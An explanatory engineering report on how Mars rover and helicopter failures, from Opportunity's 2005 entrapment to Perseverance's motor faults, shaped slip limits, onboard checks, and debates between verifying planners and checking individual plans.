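On 26 April 2005, Opportunity's drivers planned to cover about 90 metres of the Meridiani plains, which are flat, almost free of rocks and covered with low sand ripples. The rover had already crossed many ripples safely, and in February it had driven 390 metres in three sols. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) explain in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that drivers preferred "blind" driving on such ground. In this mode, the rover follows a path set on Earth and estimates its distance by counting wheel turns, which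 works as long as the wheels hardly slip.

Drivers looked for rocks and hollows in the rover's pictures and could simulate a drive on a 3D model of the ground. The rover monitored its tilt, suspension and motor current. None of these checks compared how far the wheels had turned with how far the rover had moved.

Opportunity had driven nearly 40 metres on sol 446 when its wheels began to slip in a ripple about 30 centimetres high and 2.5 metres wide, according to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*. The wheels kept turning for the remaining 50 metres of the planned drive, but the rover barely moved. It stopped only when it failed to complete a turn at the end of the drive, and by then it had dug itself in up to its wheel hubs.

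Opportunity's team spent more than a week on tests in simulated Mars conditions before choosing how to free the rover. The first careful movement moved it 2.8 centimetres, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). JPL reports that eight drives over 11 days in May moved the rover 26 centimetres, while the wheels turned far enough to cover 46 metres. Slip is the share of the wheels' travel that does not move the rover, so here it was 1 − 0.26/46, or 99.4 percent. Bell records in *Purgatory Track (right)* that Opportunity got out 38 sols after it got stuck.

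The team knew that wheels slip on Mars, but it had the wrong value for this ripple. In 2004, SpaceNews reported that drivers predicted slip on crater walls from a curve based on tests on Earth. *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues, reports that models from such tests matched slip in pure sand remarkably well, but that slip on mixed ground was extremely hard to predict. Spirit once slipped 100 percent on a 16-degree slope and only 20 percent on a 19-degree slope a few metres away, though the two patches looked the same.

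The main change after Purgatory was to measure slip during drives. The rover used visual odometry, which tracks ground features in successive pictures to calculate how far the vehicle has actually moved. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, say that it went from an "extra credit" capability to a critical safety system. Each calculation could take three minutes on the rover's slow computer, so running it continuously cut the speed from 124 metres an hour to 10. By July, the drivers were instead having the rover drive blind for a few metres, measure its slip over a 40-centimetre step and continue only if the slip was within a limit. With a check every 5 metres, it could move at roughly half its blind speed.

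The slip check cut short a 45-metre drive planned for sol 603, in October 2005. After the first 5 metres, the rover measured 44.5 percent slip against a limit of 40 percent and stopped, according to *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005), whereas at Purgatory its wheels had dug for 50 metres. Two sols later it backed out onto rock.

### Spirit at Troy, 2009

The motor of Spirit's right front wheel failed in 2006, leaving five working wheels. After that, the rover mostly drove backwards, dragging the dead wheel. In April 2009 it was driving south beside a low plateau called Home Plate, along a route that people had planned from the rover's images.

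The ground was a thin crust over loose, sulfate-rich sand, though it looked firm enough to drive on. The checks before the drive could not detect the sand because the pictures and terrain maps showed only the surface. The rover's own hazard detection could not detect it either, because it measured only the shape of the terrain.

The wheels broke through the crust at a place the team named Troy. They slipped badly during several attempts to drive on and sank about halfway into the ground. The team stopped driving in May. A slip check would have limited how deep the wheels dug on each drive, but it could not have detected the crust before a wheel broke it.

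The team worked out what had happened from the broken surface, where Spirit examined the exposed layers with the instruments on its arm. Spirit also photographed its own underside, where a rock may have been touching the body. At JPL, engineers filled a large box with a powdery mixture that behaved like the soil and tried out escape manoeuvres in it with test rovers. This work took months, and Spirit did not make its first attempt on Mars until 17 November.

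The hardware had also aged and no longer matched the model of a rover with six working wheels. Spirit was already dragging one failed wheel, which resisted every movement, and later in November the right rear wheel stopped working too. In January 2010, NASA announced that Spirit would continue as a stationary laboratory. The rover could not tilt its solar panels far enough towards the winter sun, and it last contacted Earth in March 2010.

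The team could not free Spirit with what it had learned, but Opportunity later carried a program that checked for signs that the wheels were digging in. The program stopped a drive if readings from three or more wheels were suspicious. Mars Daily reports that it ended a planned 13-metre drive in November 2016 after 85 centimetres.

### Curiosity's wheels, from 2013

Curiosity's wheels were damaged gradually, over many drives in several months. JPL had machined them from solid aluminium and, to save weight, made the skin between the treads about three-quarters of a millimetre thick. The engineers expected dents and some holes. People planned the routes and checked them for slopes, sand and rocks big enough to endanger the rover, so routes over small pointed rocks passed.

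In late 2013, pictures showed that the holes in the wheels were appearing much faster than the engineers had expected. The damage coincided with a stretch of rough ground where the wind had sharpened the rocks and many of them were fixed in place. Fixed rocks don't roll away or sink when a wheel presses on them, as loose ones do. JPL had not tested the wheels on ground like this before launch.

Engineers compared pictures of the wheels with the ground the rover had crossed, and ran wheels over sharp rocks on Earth. They found that the rover's weight caused only part of the damage. A wheel climbing over a rock has farther to travel than the wheels on flat ground, but all six turned at fixed speeds, so the other wheels pushed the climbing wheel into the rock. The thin metal also cracked from repeated bending, even without sharp rocks.

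The team began to photograph the wheels regularly and chose routes over softer ground. In February 2014 the drivers took Curiosity across a dune about a metre high to reach a smoother valley. They also drove it backwards on rough ground, which put less force on some of the wheels. When choosing routes, the team had to weigh wheel damage against the risk of getting stuck in soft ground. That August the rover slipped so much in a sandy valley that they turned it around.

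In 2017 JPL added traction control to Curiosity. The software uses suspension data to estimate how each wheel is climbing and adjusts the wheel's speed. In tests, it reduced the force on the leading wheels by 20 percent and on the middle wheels by 11 percent. JPL also gave Perseverance wheels with thicker skin and a different tread. Wheel damage has affected Curiosity's routes but has not ended its mission, and the rover had driven almost 37 kilometres by May 2025.

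### Perseverance's empty sample tube, 2021

Perseverance drills finger-sized cores of rock and seals them in tubes that a later mission might bring to Earth. Its first attempt, on 6 August 2021, was on a rock the team called Roubion. The engineers had taken more than a hundred test cores on Earth, and they planned the attempt assuming that this rock would also hold together as a core.

Verma and colleagues write that, before drilling a rock, the team checks whether it is large enough for the drill's two stabilisers, whether it might shift or fracture, and whether its surface is too uneven. Engineers also simulate the command sequences before uplink. On Mars, the drill reached its full depth and the rover stored and sealed the tube as intended, but the probe that measures the sample's height detected no sample in the tube.

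Within days, the team had ruled out a hardware fault. Pictures showed no core on the ground, and the hole and the cuttings around it suggested that the rock had crumbled into powder and fragments too small to stay in the tube. The plan had not allowed for a rock that could look solid and pass the checks but be too weak to form a core.

For the next attempt, in September, the team chose a rock that looked harder and had the rover photograph the open tube before sealing it. This time the tube contained a core. The rover now leaves a tube unsealed if the sample is shorter than a threshold, so that people can decide what to do. The empty tube from the earlier attempt is still useful as a sample of the Martian atmosphere.

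The drill also adapts to the rock's strength by measuring how fast it is cutting and adjusting its pressure, hammering and rotation. Even so, its starting settings were too strong for some of the softer rocks in Jezero's ancient river delta, and these fractured when Perseverance ground their surfaces in 2022. The team switched to a gentler starting setting, and the next rocks stayed whole. By December 2025 the rover had sealed 25 rock cores.

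Better checks don't prevent every failure, because a team may accept a known risk. In March 2025, operators warned that a rock called Great Mountain was more uneven than the drill's guidelines allowed. The scientists still wanted to grind it, and the stabilisers slipped before the drill could grind a usable patch.

### Ingenuity's last flight, 2024

The helicopter Ingenuity, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, was built for at most five test flights. It made 72, covering 17 kilometres. People on Earth planned each flight, and onboard software flew it. The software estimated the helicopter's motion by tracking features such as pebbles in pictures from a camera that pointed straight down.

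By January 2024 Ingenuity had reached a field of sand ripples with hardly any features on the ground, and flight 71 ended there in an emergency landing. The team planned flight 72 as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find out where it was. There appears to be no published account of how the team checked this plan. A hop was the least demanding flight available, but the helicopter still needed ground features to land safely.

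On 18 January, Ingenuity rose to 12 metres, hovered for a few seconds and started down. It lost contact with the rover about a metre above the ground. When contact resumed, pictures showed broken rotor blades.

JPL and the helicopter's manufacturer, AeroVironment, reconstructed the landing from limited flight data and photographs. They published the most likely sequence in December 2024. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter then touched down while moving sideways, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped sharply. This overloaded the blades, and all four broke near their tips.

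The designers of Ingenuity's software had expected textured ground, and its speed estimates became unreliable over smooth sand. Once in the air, the helicopter could not stop and wait for instructions, as a rover can. Ingenuity never flew again. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, explains that the team sent a last software update that made the helicopter record its condition and take pictures every day.

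Perseverance also had trouble with featureless ground, between 25 November and 3 December 2024. In their paper on the climb to the crater rim, Maimone and colleagues describe a 75-metre stretch that caused 34 visual odometry failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025. The failures stopped two drives. For the third, the drivers switched off the usual limit on failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover's design should let it free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink.

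### Perseverance's wheel motors, 2023 to 2026

Perseverance's steering motors worked without a fault for more than 20 kilometres, but over a four-sol period in August 2023, three of them failed to complete turns. Pictures showed that two of the wheels had pushed against mostly buried rocks that did not move. In response, the drivers planned shorter drives with fewer turns on the spot.

The stalls exposed a problem with the brakes. Perseverance has 41 brakes but only half as many brake circuits as Curiosity, so some motors have to share. When one motor stalled, its brake could not close until the motor sharing its circuit had stopped. Meanwhile, strain could spin the stalled motor backwards, and the brake then closed while the motor was moving. JPL allowed each motor only five of these "hard-brakes" in its lifetime, and by early February 2024 one steering motor had had three.

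The mission stopped driving for two weeks. Verma and colleagues report that engineers changed nine settings so that the software would respond to a high current before declaring a stall. This response keeps the motor under control until the brake closes. After driving resumed, the software used the new settings to handle several events that would probably have caused hard-brakes.

Soon afterwards, data from a drive showed one motor turning about 100 degrees after its brake should have closed. The software waited 110 milliseconds for a brake to close, a limit that came from Curiosity. Tests on the full-size rover on Earth confirmed that shared brakes could take longer, and engineers raised the wait to 250 milliseconds.

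The fix for the stalls caused the steering motors to begin showing high currents on easy ground in late 2024, because the software had stopped tracking their movement too soon after releasing them. Another settings change solved this. A motor controller's settings are a model of the motor, and changing one to fix a particular fault can make that model wrong in another situation.

JPL designed the rover to drive 20 kilometres and tested its motors for 40. By December 2025 it had driven more than 42, and NASA wanted it to last for up to 100. Engineers therefore ran motors on Earth for the equivalent of 150 kilometres, and the motors passed. During the tests, the engineers also found that the rover was using its brakes much more than they had modelled. Since September 2025, the rover has started its first drive after each sleep with a short movement that reduces wear as the brakes release.

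The tests used motors taken from the full-size test rover, which could not drive for months. When new driving software was ready in August 2025, the engineers had not finished testing it, so they sent it to Mars with the untested features switched off.

### What acts before a drive and what acts during it

Some remedies change the plan or its checks before uplink. Others let the vehicle respond to what it finds.

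| Remedy | When it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safer routes | Before | Curiosity avoids sharp, fixed rocks |
| New rules for choosing targets | Before | Perseverance's team looks for pebbles under the drill's stabilisers |
| Tests on Earth | Before | Engineers measure how long a shared brake takes to close |
| Slip limits | During | Opportunity stops after 5 metres instead of digging in |
| Control that adapts | During | Curiosity adjusts the speed of each wheel |
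| A pause for people to decide | During | Perseverance leaves a short sample unsealed |

A route or rule helps only with hazards that someone has already recognised. A slip limit stops the rover whatever causes the slip, but the team has to choose the limit. When Opportunity returned to look at Purgatory in June 2005, the limit was 30 percent. The rover tried to move 25 centimetres, moved 17.1 and stopped at 32 percent slip, according to Mars Daily.

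A ripple delayed Perseverance by several sols in 2022. The rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip, so the team planned a 200-metre drive with the usual slip limit of 60 percent. The rover stopped after 20 metres when it measured 65.5 percent. For the second attempt, the drivers allowed up to 90 percent in any single measurement, but the rover stopped again because its average slip over 1.5 metres had reached 78 percent, above a separate limit. The drivers adjusted both limits for the third attempt, and the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres. The low limits gave people a chance to look at new pictures before each new attempt.

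Since late 2024, the team has been able to match the rover's slip limits to the local ground. The rover carries several tables of expected slip for each angle of tilt, and the team picks one after measuring slip in the area. The limit can be as high as 80 percent where slopes are slippery but otherwise safe. The team first used the tables on Summerland Trail, the deceptively loose hill on the crater rim. Even with higher limits, the rover reached the top only after the drivers moved to rockier ground and tried driving backwards and across the slope. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 percent and the scientists gave up on reaching the rocks they wanted.

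A model can also be too conservative. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software rejected any path steeper than 16 degrees, a limit JPL had based on a test rover's performance in pure sand. In spring 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and for two months the software couldn't find a way through. People had to plan every metre, and drives averaged 43 metres, compared with the usual 130 for autonomous driving.

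The team raised the planning limit to 20 degrees and later, after thousands of simulated drives, to 24. It did not change a separate limit of 25 degrees on measured tilt, which the rover checks eight times a second and stops if it exceeds. Because this check doesn't depend on predictions, the team could loosen the planning limit without letting the rover tilt any further than before.

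## Verifying the planner or checking each plan

Perseverance's limit on measured tilt protects the rover in the same way whether a person or a language model planned the drive. Most other checks compare a plan with a model of the vehicle, sometimes the same model the planner used.

| System | What the check covered | When | Who or what did it | Model independent of the planner's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
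| Remote Agent | The planner, through a few hundred test plans | Before the flight | Test oracles | Partly: spacecraft engineers reviewed a small set of separate requirements |
| Earth Observing-1 | The planner, through simulated weeks | Before each release | A simulator and a safety monitor | Only the monitor |
| Earth Observing-1 | Each command | On board, just before the satellite carried it out | The executive and the fault protection | Partly: some of the executive's checks came from the planner's model |
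| Spirit and Opportunity | Each plan and its command sequences | Every planning day | MAPGEN, a simulation of the sequences, and people | Yes, apart from MAPGEN's own check |
| Perseverance's scheduler | Each of the scheduler's abilities | Before each release | Testers | Yes: written requirements |
| Perseverance's scheduler | Each plan file | Every planning day | Copilot, SSim and people | Only the flight-rule checks and people's review |
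| Perseverance's scheduler | Each activity | On Mars, as it ran | The plan controller and fault monitors | Yes: measured temperatures and battery charge |
| The drives planned by Claude | Each route | Before uplink and during the drive | A simulator, the drivers and AutoNav | Partly: the drivers and AutoNav had images from the ground |

Spirit and Opportunity's team could read and repair every plan, so it focused on checking plans. Remote Agent's team had to focus on verifying the planner, because nobody would see a plan before the probe acted on it. The missions differed too much in hardware and risk for their failure rates to show which approach is better, so the case for each depends mostly on argument.

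### Why a checker is easier to trust

A checker has a simpler task than a planner because it doesn't have to find the plan. Suppose 20 activities need the same instrument, so the rover must run them one after another. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders for the planner to search. The checker can confirm that no two activities in a given timetable overlap by comparing each pair, which takes 190 comparisons.

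For this reason, which they credit to the computer scientist Manuel Blum, Feather and Smith expected their checker for Remote Agent to be fairly easy to build. Checking the plans was easy, but translating the planner's whole constraint language was harder than their pilot study had suggested.

A team that checks each plan doesn't need to know how the planner works. JPL could test Claude's two routes without knowing how the model chose them. Such a team can also change the planner without repeating weeks of tests, as long as the checks stay the same.

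Even a well-tested planner probably contains errors. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, quotes post-release error rates of 0.1 per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's flight software and 1.4 per thousand in a broad survey of software. At these rates, Perseverance's scheduler, which had about 56,000 lines in 2022, would contain roughly 6 or 78 errors. The five reports of flaws in its code during the first year fit the lower figure, but they include only errors that someone noticed.

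The checker can also be wrong, and it gives no sign when it passes a bad plan. Feather and Smith therefore planted errors in good plans to see whether their checker found them. They also compared the planner's record of the constraints it had applied to each activity with the constraints the checker found in the plan, so a fault in either program could show up as a mismatch.

### What a check on Earth cannot do

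Perseverance recalculates its schedule about 16 times a sol, and no team on Earth can review those schedules before the rover acts on them. Reviewing a forecast of the schedule has limited value, because a small change in the vehicle or its surroundings can lead an onboard planner to a drastically different but equally valid plan, as Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*.

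An onboard checker could check each new schedule, but it would need a safe fallback whenever it rejected one. Remote Agent's executive could put the probe in a standby state and request another plan. This keeps the spacecraft safe, but the day's planned work doesn't get done.

A mission also loses time when its team rejects a bad plan on Earth. Suppose a planner makes a serious mistake in one plan out of 20, and the team repairs four out of five of the faulty plans before uplink. The team then loses one plan in a hundred. Perseverance's first 400 or so plans covered more than 700 sols, so at that rate it would have lost about seven sols.

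A checker also can't show that the planner will find a plan in time. Of the 193 planner faults that Smith and colleagues sorted, 51 led to an incorrect plan, 33 led to no plan, and the rest were in the planner's engine and interfaces. Even a perfect checker would have had no plan to check in those 33 cases. It might also approve a plan that leaves out half of the scientists' requests, since even an empty plan breaks few flight rules.

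Verifying the planner deals with these problems at their source. Smith and colleagues split the task into two claims, that the domain model guarantees the requirements and that the planner enforces the model. If both are true, every plan the planner produces is correct. A few hundred good plans do not prove either claim, because both must also hold for plans that nobody has thought of testing. Neither claim covers how long the planner takes, which needs a separate analysis like the one JPL did for Perseverance's scheduler.

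Complete proofs of the first claim exist only for small models. Becker and Smith addressed the second in the 2005 workshop papers edited by Fox and colleagues. Their program, Planware, generated schedulers from a model of the problem, and they suggested that it could also generate a proof that the scheduler's code matches the model. An outside authority could then check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. But Planware offered no such guarantee at the time, and the proof would not have covered mistakes in the model.

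A team can also make the planner easier to verify. Reich and Chien say that estimates of the testing effort influenced which algorithms JPL chose for Perseverance. The simpler scheduler never moves an activity after placing it, so the mission lost some observations.

### Checks by the executive

The executive can make the last check just before or during an activity, using measured values instead of predictions. Such a check can work even if the plan is wrong. For example, Earth Observing-1's executive closed the instrument covers that the planner had left open, and Perseverance's controller waits if a motor is still cold.

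*A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) describes runtime verification, a formal method in which a monitor compares events during execution with a stated property, such as "the rover never resends a command before the first one has finished". If the events violate the property, a separate mechanism responds. Runtime verification handles large systems and changing surroundings better than other formal methods, but it checks only the current run and can't find problems in others.

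Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, is an example of why runtime monitoring helps. Engineers had formally verified it, but a fault in its joint sensors produced readings that looked like high torque, and the control system froze and waited for instructions from Houston. Researchers later ran monitors on a copy of the hardware, and the monitors could tell a sensor fault from real high torque despite the hardware's limited computing power.

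A check at the last moment can come too late. If a rover uses too much energy in the morning, a monitor may not detect the low battery until 15:00, when the only choice left is which afternoon activities to drop. Enforcing limits on energy or data volume therefore requires predicting use as well as monitoring it. Last-moment checks also depend on the vehicle having a safe way to stop, which Ingenuity lacked in the air.

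Castano and colleagues raise the separate problem that an onboard planner can hide a failing part by working around it. If a battery slowly weakened, for example, the rover might run fewer optional activities each week while every schedule passed its checks. They recommend comparing what the spacecraft did with a range of outcomes simulated beforehand, so that operators notice the trend.

Monitors can also check for wrong assumptions. In one approach that Cardoso and colleagues review, researchers check a system against a model of its surroundings before use, then monitor whether the real surroundings match the model. On a rover, a monitor might detect that a drive had exceeded the 60-minute maximum that the planners assumed. The earlier proof would no longer apply, and the executive could switch to a more cautious plan.

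### When planner and checker share a mistake

If the planner and the checker both use 20 minutes for a motor that needs 30, they will agree on a bad plan. Perseverance's ground scheduler, Copilot, illustrates the problem, since it shares the onboard scheduler's core algorithm. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021), in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, explain that it can also simulate how the rover carries out the schedule. The likely results of three invented mistakes, in Copilot, in the SSim simulator and on the rover, are as follows:

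| Mistake | Copilot | SSim | The rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heating table gives 20 minutes instead of 30 | No warning | Probably no warning, because its temperatures are predictions | Measures the motor and delays the activity |
| The plan allows 40 minutes for a 60-minute drive | No warning | May show the longer drive, because it simulates the driving | Reschedules, or stops the drive at its cutoff |
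| The scheduling code has an error | Probably no warning | Probably no warning, because it runs the same code | Repeats the error, though fault monitors limit the damage |

Sharing the algorithm suits Copilot's main purpose of predicting what the rover will do, because a separately written scheduler would often choose a different timetable for harmless reasons.

Writing the checker as a separate program solves part of the problem. *INVAL*, the Independent PDDL plan Validator, tests a plan against domain and problem descriptions written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. If the planner used the same descriptions, INVAL has the same limits as Remote Agent's automatically generated oracle. Pecheur makes a related point about backup computers. Hardware copies usually fail at different times, but copies of a program contain the same design errors, so the Space Shuttle carried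 software of more than one design.

Mistakes in the shared information appear to cause much of the trouble in flight. On Perseverance, the heating tables caused more failed activities than the scheduler's code did. Chien says that most of Earth Observing-1's anomalies were systems engineering problems that showed up in software, rather than programming errors such as misused memory. Testing had probably removed many programming errors before launch, so they look rarer in flight than they originally were. Still, this suggests that a team with a thoroughly tested planner should work on the model next.

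An independently written model would help only if its mistakes were different from those in the planner's model. If engineers get one rule in a hundred wrong, a model with 200 rules has two wrong rules on average, and a checker that uses the same model will miss both. If a second team writes its own 200 rules and its mistakes are unrelated, the average number of rules that both teams get wrong is 0.02. But if one mistake in ten comes from a document that both teams read, the average rises to about 0.2.

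A separate check takes a lot of work to build and maintain. According to Chien, the extra specifications required for a formal check take tremendous effort to write, have little use beyond it, and may themselves be wrong. Perseverance's team had automated about 60 of its 800 flight rules shortly before landing. Writing and testing the rest at one working day per rule would take one engineer about three years, and some rules can't be automated at all. The team would also have to update the second model whenever the rover or its software changed, and investigate every disagreement between the two models.

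A short, independently written list of the events that could lose the vehicle takes much less work than a second full model. Earth Observing-1's safety monitor and the requirements for Remote Agent's plans were both lists like this. Such a list seems the best use of a small budget, because other mistakes in the model usually lose only an observation. Checking measured slip or tilt against a limit is better still, because the check doesn't depend on what either team believed about the ground.

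### Practitioners and formal-methods researchers

Chien reviewed flown autonomy software from Remote Agent onwards and found that most of the checking effort went into tests and reviews by people. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods missions used were static code analysers, which search source code for likely errors without running it. One exception was Curiosity, whose engineers used the model checker SPIN to look for timing errors in critical parts of the flight software.

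Besides the effort of writing specifications, Chien gives three reasons why formal methods are hard to apply. Spacecraft models combine geometry, continuous quantities such as energy, and several scales of time, all of which are difficult to handle with formal tools. Complete searches are often too large. The work also needs rare skills, and world-class experts did the analysis for Curiosity. Chien still calls formal methods essential for the future, because the number of tests and the work for reviewers grow too quickly as the software becomes more complex.

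Perseverance's scheduler is not yet a hard test of that warning, because people still choose the activities and JPL kept the algorithm simple. Reich and Chien (2025) describe a campaign that relied on tests of single abilities, with code analysers as the main formal tool, and call the result "overwhelmingly successful". A planner that chose its own goals would need many more tests. Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomica*, point out that the circumstances in which missions want autonomy also make it hard to test.

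Cardoso and colleagues, who approach the subject from formal methods, are also cautious about proofs, because a stated property may not capture what the engineers wanted, or a model may leave out too much of the real system. They see the main gap as a shortage of ways to combine methods so that the results cover a whole system.

One way to combine planner verification with plan checking is an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, built one for planning and execution software that JPL was adding to a CubeSat already in orbit. They could try the approach because the satellite and its experiment were small. For robots at nuclear sites, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting the safety claims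 in an assurance case to specific parts of the system and considering hardware measures to compensate for software errors. For a spacecraft, this would mean proving a few properties of the fault protection and claiming much less about the planner.

Learned software makes a complete proof even less likely. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* (Lin and Logsdon, 2026), a student review at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, concludes that complete specifications and exhaustive tests are impractical for such systems, and that evidence about a learned model doesn't automatically apply to the whole vehicle. It favours several layers of assurance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) combines neural networks that steer a satellite near another object, separate software that assures safety while they run, and a human supervisor. With a planner of that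 kind, or one like Claude, engineers have no list of rules to verify, so most of the effort has to go into checking each plan and watching the vehicle carry it out.
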